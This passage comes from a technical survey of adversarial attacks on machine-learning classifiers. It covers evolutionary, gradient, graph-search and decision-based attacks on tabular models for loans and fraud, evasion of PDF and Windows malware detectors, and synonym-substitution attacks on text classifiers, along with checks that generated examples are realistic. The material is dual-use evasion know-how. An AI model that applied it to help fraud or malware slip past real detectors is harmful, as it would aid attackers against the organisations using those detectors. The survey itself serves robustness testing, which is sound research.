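| VIME, botnets | 95.1% | 95.1% | 40.8% | 40.8% | 107 → 116 |
| STG, botnets | 95.3% | 95.3% | 95.3% | 95.3% | 105 → 119 |

The largest speedup is fivefold, on the RLN loan model. CAPGD had already broken nearly every example, so the formula predicts a total of little more than one second. The run actually took ten seconds, which suggests that starting the search takes a fixed amount of time, however few examples are left.

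On the botnet data, CAPGD, the gradient attack, finds no adversarial examples. CAA therefore finds only what the MoEvA2 search would find alone, and takes slightly more computation. Testing TabNet with CAPGD alone would give a robust accuracy of 96.1%, when the true figure is zero. Neither attack succeeded against STG or TabTransformer, even when the search ran for ten times as many generations. RLN had seemed almost as robust, but it did not withstand the longer search.

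MoEvA2 is more effective than CAPGD only on some data, although the paper describes it as the slower but more effective of the two. On the intensive-care records, CAPGD alone beat MoEvA2 alone on all five architectures. Across the twenty combinations of dataset and architecture, CAPGD reduced accuracy further in ten and MoEvA2 in eight, with two ties. Some of these differences are tiny, but on the loan data VIME's accuracy was still 24.1% under MoEvA2 and only 2.6% under CAPGD, so a tester who relied on search alone could also have overestimated a model's robustness.

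CAA gave the lowest accuracy of all the attacks in 14 combinations and tied for the lowest in five. It was almost certain to do at least as well as either of the two attacks it combines, because it counts a success by either one. It lowered accuracy by at most 6.8 percentage points more than the better of the two. Its main practical benefit is that the tester doesn't have to know beforehand which of them will work. The only combination where another attack did better was STG on the loan data, where best-first search lowered accuracy to 53.0% and CAA to 53.6%, though best-first search took more than three times as long.

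Even CAA gives only an upper limit on a model's robustness. It reduced STG's accuracy on the loan data to 38.5% with a distance budget of 1, but only to 48.9% with a budget of 5. Every record within a distance of 1 is also within a distance of 5, so a perfect attack would do at least as well with the larger budget. CAPGD's first step is twice the budget, so it may skip past adversarial examples close to the original record, and the search has far more space to cover.

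### Use since 2025

Simonetto and colleagues argued that CAA should be the minimum test for any new defence or architecture for tabular data. The *TabularBench* benchmark adopted CAA, and so did *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*, which calls MoEvA2 the state of the art for search under domain constraints. That study attacked TabPFNv2 and TabICL, two models pretrained on synthetic tables. They classify a new record without further training, by comparing it with up to 10,000 labelled examples supplied as input. The study also attacked a random forest and XGBoost, which have no gradients, so for them CAA amounts to MoEvA2 alone.

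| Model | Loans | Phishing | Intensive care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 64.6 → 27.5% | 95.9 → 48.3% | 49.3 → 11.0% |
| XGBoost | 67.9 → 10.3% | 97.4 → 16.3% | 80.4 → 35.7% |
| TabPFNv2 | 59.7 → 9.0% | 97.1 → 25.2% | 70.7 → 30.8% |
| TabICL | 59.6 → 10.2% | 96.7 → 20.2% | 75.5 → 30.5% |
| STG | 66.0 → 52.6% | 93.3 → 56.9% | 77.6 → 63.6% |

The newest models were no safer than older ones, and STG, a specialised neural network, held up best on all three data sets. The second stage made the attack much stronger against TabICL. On phishing addresses, CAPGD lowered TabICL's accuracy only to 82.9%, and the search then lowered it to 20.2%.

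The same study tested the examples CAA had made for each model on the other models. On the loan data, examples made for the VIME network reduced the random forest's accuracy to 6.5%, while attacking the forest directly reduced it only to 27.5%. The constraints don't depend on the model, so the transferred examples remain valid, and the direct search had evidently missed many valid adversarial examples for the forest. On the other two data sets, the direct attack on the forest worked best. Still, the loan result is a reason to distrust a low success rate for MoEvA2 on a forest until someone has also tried examples made for a neural network trained for the same task.

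Much of the praise for these attacks comes from people who helped develop them. Three of CAA's authors also worked on the study of foundation models. Dyrmishi, who worked on MoEvA2, led the 2025 review that calls CAA an interesting hybrid and recommends matching the parts of an attack to the structure of the data.

Other groups know of these attacks but often choose different ones. Ben-Tov and colleagues developed CaFA and compared it with C-PGD, the gradient attack introduced in the same paper as MoEvA2. They contrast CaFA's solver, which guarantees that a repaired record satisfies the mined rules, with methods that treat the constraints as an objective to approximate. MoEvA2 also accepts a record only if its penalty is zero, so the contrast is weaker than it sounds. The solver's advantage is that it solves directly for a valid record instead of relying on a search to find one. The study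 of foundation models rejected CaFA because its rule-mining tool cannot handle as many constraints as these data sets have. Yadav and colleagues chose CaFA in November 2026 for their tests of kernel machines, which classify a record by its similarity to training records.

MoEvA2 is less visible outside research on tabular data. Dong and colleagues compare eight representative evolutionary attacks in a table, including methods for images, prompts and malware, but none for records with domain constraints.

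Two other studies from 2026 use only the gradient half of CAA. *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* runs a simplified attack modelled on CAPGD and leaves a comparison with the full CAPGD and CAA to future work. Zeng and colleagues cite MoEvA2 in *FraudBench* but attack their neural networks with CAPGD. For XGBoost, which CAPGD cannot attack, they use black-box methods that ignore the constraints, then filter the results. Their own experiments on a neural network showed that such filtering hides almost all of the vulnerability. MoEvA2 takes the constraints into account during the search and needs only the model's scores, so it could test the tree models in *FraudBench* in the way Zeng and colleagues recommend.

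## Choosing another search when scores, costs or models differ

MoEvA2 needs the model's probability for every candidate and measures each change by Euclidean distance. But some attackers see only "approve" or "reject", and some care more about how much money a change costs. Other searches suit these cases, and a few exploit the structure of a particular type of model. Most of these searches handle fewer domain constraints than MoEvA2.

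### Finding the cheapest change on a graph

Kulynych, Hayes and colleagues (2018), in *Evading Classifiers in Discrete Domains with Provable Optimality Guarantees*, describe the attacker's options as a graph. Each node is a version of the input, and each edge is a change the attacker can make, with an assigned cost. The cost of an altered input is the sum of the edge costs along the path from the starting example. The tester enforces the constraints by leaving out edges that lead to invalid records.

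Uniform-cost search explores this graph by taking the lowest-cost record from a queue and checking the model's decision on it. If the decision is unchanged, the search adds every record one change away to the queue and repeats. The first record that changes the decision provably has the lowest cost, because the search has already tried every record that costs less. The proof requires only that no change has a negative cost, so it holds for any type of model. The search needs only the model's decisions, not its probabilities.

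The number of possible records makes the search difficult. Eleven features with 20 possible values each allow about 200 trillion combinations. A* search reduces the work by exploring records in order of the cost so far plus an estimate of the remaining cost. It still finds the lowest-cost evasion if the estimate never exceeds the true remaining cost.

For a linear model, which adds up weighted features, this estimate is easy to calculate. Suppose the score must fall by 0.6, the largest weight is 0.2, and changing any feature by one unit costs 1. Each unit of change lowers the score by at most 0.2, so the remaining cost is at least 0.6 / 0.2 = 3. If reaching a record has already cost 4, any path through it will cost at least 7, and A* first tries paths that could cost less.

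Kulynych and colleagues tested this on a linear Twitter bot detector that was 88% accurate. They divided each numerical feature into 20 ranges and let the attacker move one feature by one range at a time. For the 41 test accounts that the detector classified as bots, the fewest changes needed to evade detection averaged 2.2, rising to 3.9 when the detector had to be at least 75% confident that the account was human.

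A* examined up to 32 times fewer records than uniform-cost search, although calculating the estimates sometimes cancelled out the time saved. Multiplying the estimate by 5 made the search about a thousand times faster. The search then guarantees only that the result costs at most five times the minimum, but in the basic attack every example still had the minimum cost.

A reliable estimate is harder to obtain for non-linear models. The researchers approximated one from the gradient of a support vector machine, a model that can draw curved boundaries between classes. The approximation can be too high, so it doesn't guarantee that the search will find the example with the lowest cost, but every example found this way did have the lowest cost.

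The guarantee also covers only the changes in the graph. Each edge in the Twitter graph changes one feature, so an edge can add an app to an account's list without raising the account's app count. A tester could combine the two changes in a single edge. Likewise, an edge in a loan graph could lower the amount and recompute the instalment.

### Attackers who count money

Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso build on this method in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, which distinguishes two kinds of attacker. A cost-bounded attacker has a fixed budget and accepts any evasion within it. A utility-bounded attacker subtracts the cost from the expected gain and goes ahead only if the profit is large enough. This attacker might spend $150 to disguise a fraudulent payment of $2,000 but not one of $100.

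Their search, Universal Greedy, chooses the change that improves the score most per dollar:

(f(t) − f(v)) / c(v, t)

Here v is the current record, t is the altered one, f is the model's score for the class the attacker wants, and c is the price of the change. If a new email domain costs $1 and raises the score by 0.10, while a new device costs $5 and raises it by 0.20, the search changes the email domain first.

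Universal Greedy keeps only one record in its queue, so it can't guarantee the lowest cost. Keeping 10 or 100 records did not noticeably raise the success rate. On average, Universal Greedy's examples cost 1.8 times the minimum found by uniform-cost search. The median example matched that minimum, but a few cost over 100 times as much.

On a data set of about 600,000 card transactions, the attacker could change the card type, email domain and device type. The average profit per successful attack ranged from about $10 to $125, depending on the model. These profits depend on estimates of what each change costs. A tester who doesn't know what an attacker would pay can use low estimates, since a model that withstands an attacker with low costs also withstands one with the same budget and higher costs.

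Kireev and colleagues deliberately avoided features that depend on each other. Best-first search, the general method behind these attacks, did much worse when Simonetto and colleagues ran it on data with such dependencies. Against a TabTransformer trained on phishing addresses, it lowered accuracy only from 93.6% to 93.2%, while MoEvA2 lowered it to 18.2%. Overall, it added only five successes to those of CAPGD and MoEvA2.

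Best-first search was also slow. Against TabNet on the intensive-care data, it took 10,472 seconds, while CAA took 25. But on the botnet data, where CAPGD found no adversarial examples, best-first search cut TabNet's accuracy from 96.1% to 13.0%. The tested version did not support relationships between features, so the comparison does not show how well a graph with combined changes would work.

### When the attacker sees only the decision

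*Boundary on the Table*, by Kazoom and colleagues, describes an attack that needs only decisions and works in three steps:

1. **Expand.** Make larger and larger random changes until the decision changes, favouring features with high SHAP values, which estimate how much each feature contributes to a prediction.
2. **Bisect.** Test points between the last unsuccessful record and the first successful one, halving the gap each time.
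3. **Refine.** Move features back towards their original values as long as the decision stays changed.

Suppose the model rejects a loan of 10,000 and approves one of 8,000. Bisection tests 9,000 next. If the model approves that too, the boundary lies between 9,000 and 10,000. Four more tests narrow that range to 62.50.

The attack succeeded on 95% to 100% of examples for eight models and five data sets. These figures are hard to interpret because in two of the data sets, one of tic-tac-toe boards and one of weights and distances on a balance scale, the features determine the correct answer exactly. Changing a square or a weight can therefore change the true class, in which case the model may be right to change its decision. Kazoom and colleagues report the number of iterations but not the total number of queries, and their analysis of query use leaves out the SHAP values.

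Two older decision-based attacks come from image research. The Boundary Attack starts from a misclassified input and takes random steps along the decision boundary towards the original. HopSkipJump makes small random changes near the boundary, checks which ones change the model's decision, and uses the results to estimate the best direction to move.

Silva and colleagues tested both on a network intrusion detector built with CatBoost, another boosted-tree method, using two numerical and two categorical features (protocol and connection state). They also tested ZOO, which estimates gradients from small changes in the score, and A2PM, which was designed for tabular data. In the constrained versions of the image attacks, a final step rounds whole-number features and keeps only the column with the largest value for each categorical feature. The table shows the share of 1,000 records whose prediction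 changed.

| Attack | Original version | Constrained version | Seconds, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | 68.8% | 9.4% | 422 |
| HopSkipJump | 81.8% | 42.9% | 196 |
| ZOO | 0% | 0% | 2 |
| A2PM | – | 89.2% | 0.17 |

ZOO probably failed because the score of a tree model is flat almost everywhere, so small changes reveal no slope.

The original HopSkipJump produced mostly impossible records. Columns for the connection state should contain 0 or 1, but some reached 247,739. The constrained version avoids such values, but it applies the rules only after the attack has finished, so the correction can restore the model's original decision. Silva and colleagues suggest that future versions enforce them at every step.

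Their tool also combines the results into a robustness score from 0 to 100, discounting attacks that produce unrealistic records. With the original attacks, the detector scored 83, or "very robust". With the constrained attacks and A2PM, it scored 65 on average and 13 in the worst case. The worst-case score is more useful, because adding an unsuitable attack raises the average and makes the model look safer. This average includes ZOO, which changed no predictions.

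### Changes that follow patterns in the data

*Adaptative Perturbation Patterns* (Vitorino, Oliveira and Praça, 2022) introduced A2PM, an attack designed to keep changes valid and consistent with each class of network traffic. One type of pattern stores the range of values a feature takes within a class, and another stores which values occur together, such as a protocol and the services that use it. A2PM draws changes from these patterns and repeats until the model misclassifies the record or the attack reaches a limit. The limit was 15 iterations in *An Adversarial Robustness Benchmark for Enterprise Network Intrusion Detection* (2024) and 30 attempts in *Towards Adversarial Realism and Robust Learning for IoT Intrusion Detection and Classification* (2023).

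A2PM was over a thousand times faster than constrained HopSkipJump and changed twice as many predictions. Two of A2PM's three inventors also worked on the comparison. Switching one category adds 2 to the distance, and A2PM's median distance was 2.05, so a typical example probably switched the protocol or the connection state and barely changed the numerical features. The distance doesn't show whether an attacker could make that switch and still carry out the same attack.

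Recording combinations rules out some impossible examples that checking each category separately would allow. For example, a network flow can have exactly one protocol and one state but combine UDP with a connection reset, which exists only in TCP. But ranges and lists of combinations cannot express an equation such as the instalment formula.

*PermuteAttack* (Hashemi and Fathi, 2020) also takes new values from real data, using a genetic algorithm in which each mutation replaces a feature's value with one from the same column of the training data. It aims to explain credit-scoring decisions through counterfactuals, which are altered applications that would have received a different answer. The fitness function rewards a change in the model's score and subtracts weighted penalties for the number of altered features and the distance from the original application.

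On German Credit, a public set of 1,000 loan records, the search reversed a small random forest's decisions for all 400 test records, changing an average of 2.35 of the 20 features. When it could change only age, foreign-worker status, and a feature combining sex and marital status, it still reversed 105 decisions. The method is therefore useful for finding possible discrimination as well as security weaknesses.

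A counterfactual does not always reveal an error. For one customer, adding a guarantor lowered the predicted probability of default from 63% to 47%. A real guarantor reduces the lender's risk, so the new decision may be correct.

Real values in each column may not fit together. Hashemi and Fathi therefore added a version that draws new values from training records that resemble the candidate in its other features. When several features change, it redraws them in turn over five rounds, a technique called Gibbs sampling. They then trained a second model to tell real records from generated ones. It failed to detect 12% of the examples from the simple version and 49% from the version with Gibbs sampling. The second set was evidently harder to recognise, but the test does not check any specific rule, and a better detector might have caught more.

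### Moving from leaf to leaf

If the tester has full access to a tree model, a search can use the model's cut-offs directly. Each input reaches one leaf in each tree, and all inputs that reach the same set of leaves receive the same score. *An Efficient Adversarial Attack for Tree Ensembles* (Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh, 2020) searches over these sets instead of individual feature values, so it has to test only one input for each set.

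Each set of leaves corresponds to a box, meaning a range for every feature. If one tree's leaf requires an instalment of at most 325 and another's requires more than 300, the box allows instalments above 300 and up to 325. For an applicant with an instalment of 332.14, the closest allowed instalment is 325.

LT-Attack starts with any misclassified input. It looks at sets of leaves that differ from the current set in exactly one leaf, keeps those that still give a misclassification, and moves to the one closest to the original example. It stops when no such move shortens the distance. Changing one leaf may require changing several features at once, so the search can escape points where changing one feature at a time would get stuck.

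It was compared with other attacks on a model that classifies handwritten digits, with 200 trees for each of the ten classes. Distance here is the largest change to any pixel, as a multiple of the smallest possible change.

| Attack | Distance | Seconds per example |
|---|---|---|
| Exact solver (Kantchelian and colleagues) | 1 | 375 |
| LT-Attack | 2.07 | 0.237 |
| Cube | 4 | 4.42 |
| HopSkipJump | 8.36 | 1.8 |
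| SignOPT | 13.93 | 3.7 |

Cube, HopSkipJump and SignOPT don't use the tree structure, so part of LT-Attack's advantage comes from its greater access to the model.

LT-Attack minimises distance without checking domain constraints. An instalment of 325 breaks the formula if the loan stays at 10,000, but the same box may contain valid records. For example, lowering the loan to 9,780 gives an instalment of 324.84, which is within the range. A tester could extend the method by using a solver to look for a valid record in each box. The solver would handle only the constraints and a list of ranges. Zhang and colleagues did not try this extension, but it might help with forests, where MoEvA2's small steps often fail to cross a cut-off.

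### Training a model to produce the examples

The searches described so far start from scratch for every input. A generative model can instead learn to produce adversarial examples and then create each one in a single step. *Deep generative models as an adversarial attack strategy for tabular machine learning* (Dyrmishi, Stoian and colleagues, 2024) adapted four generators designed for tabular data. Each takes a starting example and returns an altered version. Training rewards the generator for imitating real data, fooling the target model and keeping the change small.

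Nearly all the records from an ordinary tabular generator can break constraints, so Dyrmishi and colleagues added a repair layer that checks records against linear inequalities and some if-then rules and makes small corrections where needed. The layer can run during training or only when the generator produces examples.

On HELOC, the public credit data set, the repair raised the success rate of AdvWGAN, the best of the four generators, from 31% to 93% against an RLN network. The network already misclassified 28% of unaltered inputs, and the study counts these as successes, so the attack achieved very little without the repair.

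The other three generators were much weaker, and none of the four worked on the intensive-care data. The table compares the best version of AdvWGAN with two other attacks on the RLN network. FSP is a fourth data set with known constraints.

| Data set | Error without attack | AdvWGAN | CAPGD | MoEvA2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | 4% | 73% | 83% | 86% |
| Intensive care | 19% | 17% | 41% | 45% |
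| HELOC | 28% | 93% | 32% | 99% |
| FSP | 24% | 73% | 25% | 92% |

On the intensive-care data, AdvWGAN's success rate is below the model's error rate without any attack. This can happen because an output that is invalid or too far from the original counts as a failure, even if the model misclassified the original.

Across three networks, MoEvA2 had the highest success rate in nine of twelve cases. C-PGD, the older gradient attack, beat CAPGD on the phishing and intensive care data for all three networks. This is another reason to keep C-PGD in a test.

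The main advantage of a generator is speed. AdvWGAN with repair took 2 to 25 minutes to train, depending on the data, and then produced its samples in less than 0.2 seconds. This could help a developer who needs many examples for hardening. But the generator is trained to fool one particular model, so it may need retraining whenever that model changes.

### Matching the search to the test

If the constraints include equations and the model returns probabilities, MoEvA2 remains the better starting point, or CAA if gradients are also available. The table compares the alternatives and lists the constraints that their published versions handle. The computation figures come from different data and computers, so they indicate only rough scale.

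| Search | Access needed | Model type | Constraints supported | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform-cost search | Decisions | Any | Any that the tester builds into the graph | Impractical with many features |
| A* | Full access for a proof | Mainly linear | Same as uniform-cost search | Up to 32 times fewer records examined |
| Universal Greedy | Probabilities | Any | Ranges, categories and prices | Thousands of queries per example |
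| *Boundary on the Table* | Decisions | Any | Ranges, types and categories | Up to 10 iterations; total queries unknown |
| HopSkipJump, constrained | Decisions | Any | Whole numbers and categories | About 0.2 seconds per example |
| A2PM | Decisions and sample data | Any | Ranges and known combinations | 0.17 seconds per 1,000 examples |
| LT-Attack | Full access | Tree ensembles | None | About 0.2 seconds per example |
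| PermuteAttack | Probabilities and training data | Any | Values found in real records | Up to 100 generations per example |
| AdvWGAN with repair | Gradients and training data | Neural networks | Linear inequalities and some if-then rules | Minutes of training, then under a second |

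## Checking that a generated example could exist and keeps its label

A generated record can satisfy every written constraint and change the model's decision without revealing a weakness in the model. The record may not match any real object, or the new decision may be correct for the altered record.

### Why passing the constraints is not enough

Simonetto and colleagues point out that every record computed from a real object satisfies the domain constraints by construction. A record that breaks a correctly written constraint therefore can't be real. But a record that satisfies every listed constraint may still be impossible, because the list may be incomplete. Suppose a phishing detector counts the characters, digits and letters in a web address, and the tester has specified only that an address can't have more digits than characters or more letters than characters. A search could return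 a record with 20 characters, 12 digits and 12 letters. It satisfies both constraints, but no such address exists, because the digits and letters alone would take up 24 characters.

Even with a complete list of constraints, the tester would know only that a matching object could exist. The tester would still have to find it, because the feature mapping φ seldom has an inverse that turns a list of numbers back into an object.

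Pierazzi and colleagues explain that this matters less when φ, the mapping from inputs to features, is differentiable. An image classifier computes its internal features from the pixels with smooth functions, so an attacker can use gradients to work out how to change each pixel. Counting the digits in an address has no gradient to follow, so the attacker has to edit the address, recompute the counts and check how the classifier's output changes.

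Pierazzi and colleagues also prove that an attack on real objects can exist only if a valid adversarial example exists in the feature space. If an exact solver proves that there is none, the tester can stop, provided that the constraints aren't too strict. If there is a valid example, an attack is guaranteed to exist when the attacker can produce every feature change that the constraints allow. A loan applicant can produce nearly all of the allowed changes to the fields on the form, but someone altering a program can't, because one edit can affect many features.

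These side effects can undo an attack. Suppose a lender rejects applicants who score 0.5 or more, and a search finds a record that scores 0.49. If building the real application changes another feature and adds 0.04 to the score, the lender rejects it at 0.53. A record that scored 0.30 would still have passed. Attackers usually can't calculate side effects in advance, so it makes sense to continue the search some way past the threshold.

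### Four conditions for a real object

Pierazzi and colleagues write z for the original object and T(z) for the altered one, where T is a sequence of edits. In these terms, their four conditions for a realistic attack are:

1. **Available transformations.** The attacker can carry out every edit in T.
2. **Preserved semantics.** z and T(z) give the same result on every test in a chosen set. No general procedure can decide whether two programs behave identically, so the definition relies on tests.
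3. **Plausibility.** T(z) looks genuine to a person who inspects it, which usually takes human judges to establish.
4. **Robustness to preprocessing.** A(T(z)) = T(z) for every expected cleaning step A, meaning that cleaning leaves the altered object unchanged.

For a loan application, the available edits are changes to the form. The applicant must still end up with a useful amount of money, which the bank study ensured by setting a minimum overdraft of 1,000 units. A loan officer can judge whether the edited application is plausible.

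The cleaning step may simply round values. In an earlier example, a tree approved instalments of up to 325, and lowering a loan from 10,000 to 9,780 reduced the instalment to 324.84. If the lender's software rounds loans to the nearest 100, the loan becomes 9,800, the instalment rises to 325.50, and the tree rejects the application.

Many attacks do not account for preprocessing. Pierazzi and colleagues compared ten earlier attacks on images, sound, text and software. Three did not explicitly account for preprocessing, and another four would not withstand at least one condition discussed in the publications that describe them.

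They then designed an attack on an Android malware detector to meet all four conditions. The attack found an evasive version of every detected malicious app that their software could process without an error. They also installed and started the altered apps on a simulated phone, but they acknowledge that such a test can't explore every path through an app.

### Searches that alter files and programs

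A search can avoid inverting φ by altering the object itself and computing its features only to score it. Xu, Qi and Evans (2016) did this with malicious PDF files in *Automatically Evading Classifiers*. Their system, EvadeML, uses genetic programming, which evolves structures such as trees instead of lists of numbers. The target classifier scores each altered file, and a separate program, the oracle, opens the file in a sandbox (an isolated environment for running untrusted software) to check whether it still behaves maliciously. A file counts as a success only if the classifier labels it benign and it still behaves maliciously in the sandbox.

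CoEvA2 and MoEvA2 keep some invalid candidates because a later change may repair them. EvadeML instead replaces broken files with other candidates or with the original, since random edits are unlikely to restore lost behaviour.

EvadeML found evasive versions of all 500 starting files for both classifiers tested. One of the classifiers was Hidost, whose developers had designed it to resist evasion. In their own test, a simulated attack raised the number of malicious files that Hidost missed only from 28 to 30 out of 5,000. However, the 500 files were not a random sample, because EvadeML could use only files that still worked after its software took them apart and reassembled them. According to Pierazzi and colleagues, EvadeML's attack also relied on superficial features that a cleaning step could remove.

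AIMED, an evolutionary attack on detectors of malicious Windows programs, includes a functionality check in its fitness score. The survey *Adversarial Attacks against Windows PE Malware Detection* (2021) lists the score's four components: whether the program still works, how often it is detected, how similar it is to the original, and how many generations have passed. AIMED's predecessor, ARMED, made random changes and tested the results in a sandbox. Another attack, MDEA, does not check functionality, so its successes may include programs that no longer work.

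In the hardening study by Dyrmishi and colleagues, AIMED took an average of 45.3 seconds per example, compared with 36 seconds for MoEvA2 on malware features. The difference is small, so running time is probably not the main reason to prefer the feature space. Designing edits that preserve a program's function is a greater burden. Testers also need an isolated machine to avoid damaging their own systems.

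Evolutionary search now works directly on many kinds of objects. Dong and colleagues list programs, retrieved passages and language model prompts, each with its own mutation and crossover methods.

### Replacing words in a text

Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, developed a genetic algorithm that replaces words with synonyms. Each mutation picks a word at random and chooses a replacement in three steps:

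1. Find the eight nearest words in an embedding, which represents words as points and places synonyms close together, and discard any that are too far away.
2. Keep the four that best fit the surrounding text, according to a language model.
3. Insert the one that most increases the model's score for the class the attacker wants.

Crossover takes each word at random from one of two parent texts. The attack fails if it needs more than 20 generations or changes more than 20% of a film review.

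The population-based search succeeded on 97% of 1,000 reviews, compared with 52% for a greedy version without a population. In one review, it replaced "terrible" with "horrific" and "kids" with "youngsters", among other changes. The model had been 78% confident that the review was negative and became 59.8% confident that it was positive. A reader would still see a negative review, so the model's new prediction was wrong.

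The filters don't guarantee such results, because they only estimate what a reader would think. *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (2021) notes that a word can fit the context without preserving the meaning. For example, "good" and "bad" both fit in "the film was ___". *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (Chiang, 2022) found that four widely used methods often produce replacements that are ungrammatical or change the meaning. One cause is that methods using synonym lists ignore which sense of a word the sentence uses.

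### When the new decision is correct

A valid adversarial example has to change the model's decision, but the definition doesn't require the new decision to be wrong. The tester also needs y(x) = y(x₀), where y(x) is the correct label for x.

For malware, a test of the program's function also confirms the label, because a program that still does harm is still malicious. Credit applications have no equivalent test. Suppose an applicant who earns 2,800 a month asks for 9,000 instead of 10,000. The instalment falls from 332.14 to 298.93, or from 11.9% to 10.7% of income, and the model switches its decision to "approve". The applicant could submit this application, but a smaller instalment is easier to pay, so the correct label may have changed too and the model may be right.

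To check whether the label still holds, the lender can't grant both the original and the altered loan and compare the outcomes. The altered record may also lack the information needed to decide. An applicant might change the stated purpose from "business" to "home repairs" but spend the money on the business anyway. The risk is then the same, and a model that approves the loan only because of the new purpose has made an error. If the applicant does repair the house, the model receives the same record, but the risk may be lower and the approval correct.

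A tester can avoid much of this doubt by allowing only changes that should not make the applicant a better risk. For instance, the constraint "loan amount ≥ original loan amount" rules out approvals obtained by borrowing less. An expert has to specify the allowed direction of each change, and the search will miss some real errors, but the errors it finds are easier to defend as real.

### What distance can guarantee

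A perturbation budget might seem to protect the label, since a nearly identical applicant should deserve the same decision. Simonetto and colleagues justify the budget differently, as a way to keep changes imperceptible. To protect the label, distance must also limit how much the true risk can change. Let p(x) be the true probability of default, and suppose that for some constant K

|p(x) − p(x₀)| ≤ K · ‖x − x₀‖

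If the lender should reject applicants whose true risk is 0.50 or more, and this applicant's true risk is 0.62, the label cannot change as long as K · ε is at most 0.12. With a budget ε of 0.05, this holds for any K up to 2.4. But testers don't know K, and an applicant with a true risk of 0.51 has a margin of only 0.01.

L2 distance also gives all scaled features equal weight. Suppose a bank rescales overdraft amounts from a range of 0 to 100 million to a range of 0 to 1. Raising a request from 1,000 to 1 million then moves the record by only about 0.01, although the bank could lose a thousand times as much. Switching between two similar account types under one-hot encoding moves it by √2 (about 1.41). A distance limit of 0.05 would therefore allow the larger overdraft but rule out the harmless change of account type.

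The overdraft attack shows that the direction of a change can be a better guide than its size to whether an example keeps its label. All its successful runs raised the requested amount to 100 million. A customer whom the bank should refuse a smaller overdraft doesn't become a better risk by asking for the maximum, so these approvals are very probably errors, however much the records changed. The version of the attack without the amount objective is harder to judge because it changed other features slightly, and some of those changes could reflect a real improvement in the customer's finances. Some of the original labels were also uncertain, since they were the bank's own estimates.

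Other distance measures can reflect the domain better. Dyrmishi and colleagues mention one for payment fraud that accounts for how important each feature is and whether people check it. Such a measure can help predict whether staff will notice a change, but it doesn't establish the correct label.

### Asking people about altered text

Most people can judge whether a film review is positive, so researchers can ask them whether an altered review keeps its label. Alzantot and colleagues showed 100 altered reviews to 20 volunteers, and 92.3% of the answers matched the original sentiment. The volunteers did not label unaltered reviews for comparison.

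*Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) reported a less favourable result for the same attack. Crowd workers rated their agreement that the changes preserved the meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Ten people rated each example, and the researchers set 4 as the lowest acceptable average. Examples from the genetic attack averaged 2.70, and those from TextFooler, a greedy synonym attack, averaged 3.28.

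The wording of the question affects the answers. Morris and colleagues argue that people call two sentences "similar" when most of the words match, even if the meanings differ. Judges also disagree with one another. On average, only about five of the ten chose the most common answer.

The two studies don't contradict each other, because a review can change its meaning and still be negative. Morris and colleagues give an example where the label changes but the meaning doesn't. If a model distinguishes modern English from older English, replacing "why" with "wherefore" can change the correct answer. Testers should therefore check whether an edit changes the property that determines the label. In one TextFooler example, "riveting" became "baffling" and "romantic ride" became "sappy motorbike". The model changed its prediction to negative, which is a reasonable label for the edited text.

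Morris and colleagues then tightened TextFooler's similarity limits until people agreed on average that the meaning survived, and added a grammar checker. On three sets of reviews, the attack's success rate fell from 85–93% to 5–14%, so most of the original successes had depended on loose limits. But the lower figures may understate the model's weakness, because strict automatic limits can also reject valid replacements.

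Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, ran a larger study with 378 participants, nine word-substitution attacks and more than 3,000 short reviews. Each participant first judged five altered and five unaltered texts, and never saw both versions of the same text. The table shows the overall results and the results for five of the attacks. FGA, IGA and PSO are evolutionary attacks, and FGA is a faster version of the one by Alzantot and colleagues.

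| Text | Labelled correctly | Suspected of being altered |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 88.8% | 21.4% |
| All nine attacks | 71.9% | 60.3% |
| IGA | 87.5% | 59.1% |
| FGA | 84.2% | 46.5% |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 61.5% |
| PSO | 63.5% | 68.5% |
| BAE | 55.4% | 50.6% |

People gave 28.1% of altered texts the wrong label, but they also mislabelled 11.2% of unaltered ones. If they read both kinds equally well, about 22% of the altered texts had really changed sentiment:

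(0.888 − 0.719) / (0.888 − 0.112) ≈ 0.22

Some altered texts may instead have been too unclear to label. Participants rated the clarity of altered texts at 2.60 out of 4, compared with 3.44 for unaltered texts.

The share of words changed, which roughly corresponds to distance in tabular data, did not affect how often people chose the correct label. But people were more suspicious of texts with more changed words. Limiting the number of changes may therefore make an attack harder to notice without making the text more likely to keep its label.

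A search may also favour replacements that alter the label. In *Double Perturbation* (2021), annotators judged the sentiment of sentences before and after a synonym swap. The sentiment stayed the same in 85% of the original sentences, but in only 71% of those the attack had constructed so that the swap would change the model's prediction. A tester who checks replacements only in ordinary sentences could therefore underestimate how often the attack changes the correct label.

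### Recognisable images with the wrong label

Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, considered separately whether people recognise an image as belonging to the domain and whether it still shows what it showed before. They recruited 220 people to judge images from five test generators. Two people judged each image, and the researchers discarded an image if the two disagreed about whether it belonged to the domain.

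The results for photographs of house numbers show why both questions matter. Each generator produced 100 images intended to show the digit 5.

| Generator | What it alters | Recognisable | Recognisable images that kept their label |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | Pixels | 77% | 79% |
| DLFuzz | Pixels | 96% | 50% |
| Sinvad | A generative model's compressed representation | 90% | 9% |
| Feature Perturbations | A generative model's internal features | 81% | 46% |
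| DeepJanus | The digit's outline | 61% | 9% |

Sinvad usually produced a clear house number, but it was no longer a 5. If both people and the classifier read such an image as a 1, the classifier is right. The study used only one digit. People agreed on just 68% to 76% of each generator's images, so the percentages describe the easier cases.

Riccio and Tonella also tested two automatic validators, which learn to reconstruct real images and reject any that they reconstruct poorly. The validators' decisions matched human judgements 78% of the time. They rejected nearly all of DeepJanus's house-number images, including about 46 that both human judges recognised as digits. These validators measure resemblance to the training data and don't check the label. The same limitation probably applies when testers accept table records because they look statistically typical.

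### An order for the checks

Automatic checks are cheaper than expert review, so testers should run them first:

1. **Check the constraints again.** Convert the record to its original units, round it as the real system would, and use code that is separate from the attack.
2. **Build the object.** Fill in the form or write the address, then send it through the complete system, including any cleaning steps. If this isn't possible, describe the example as valid but not as realisable.
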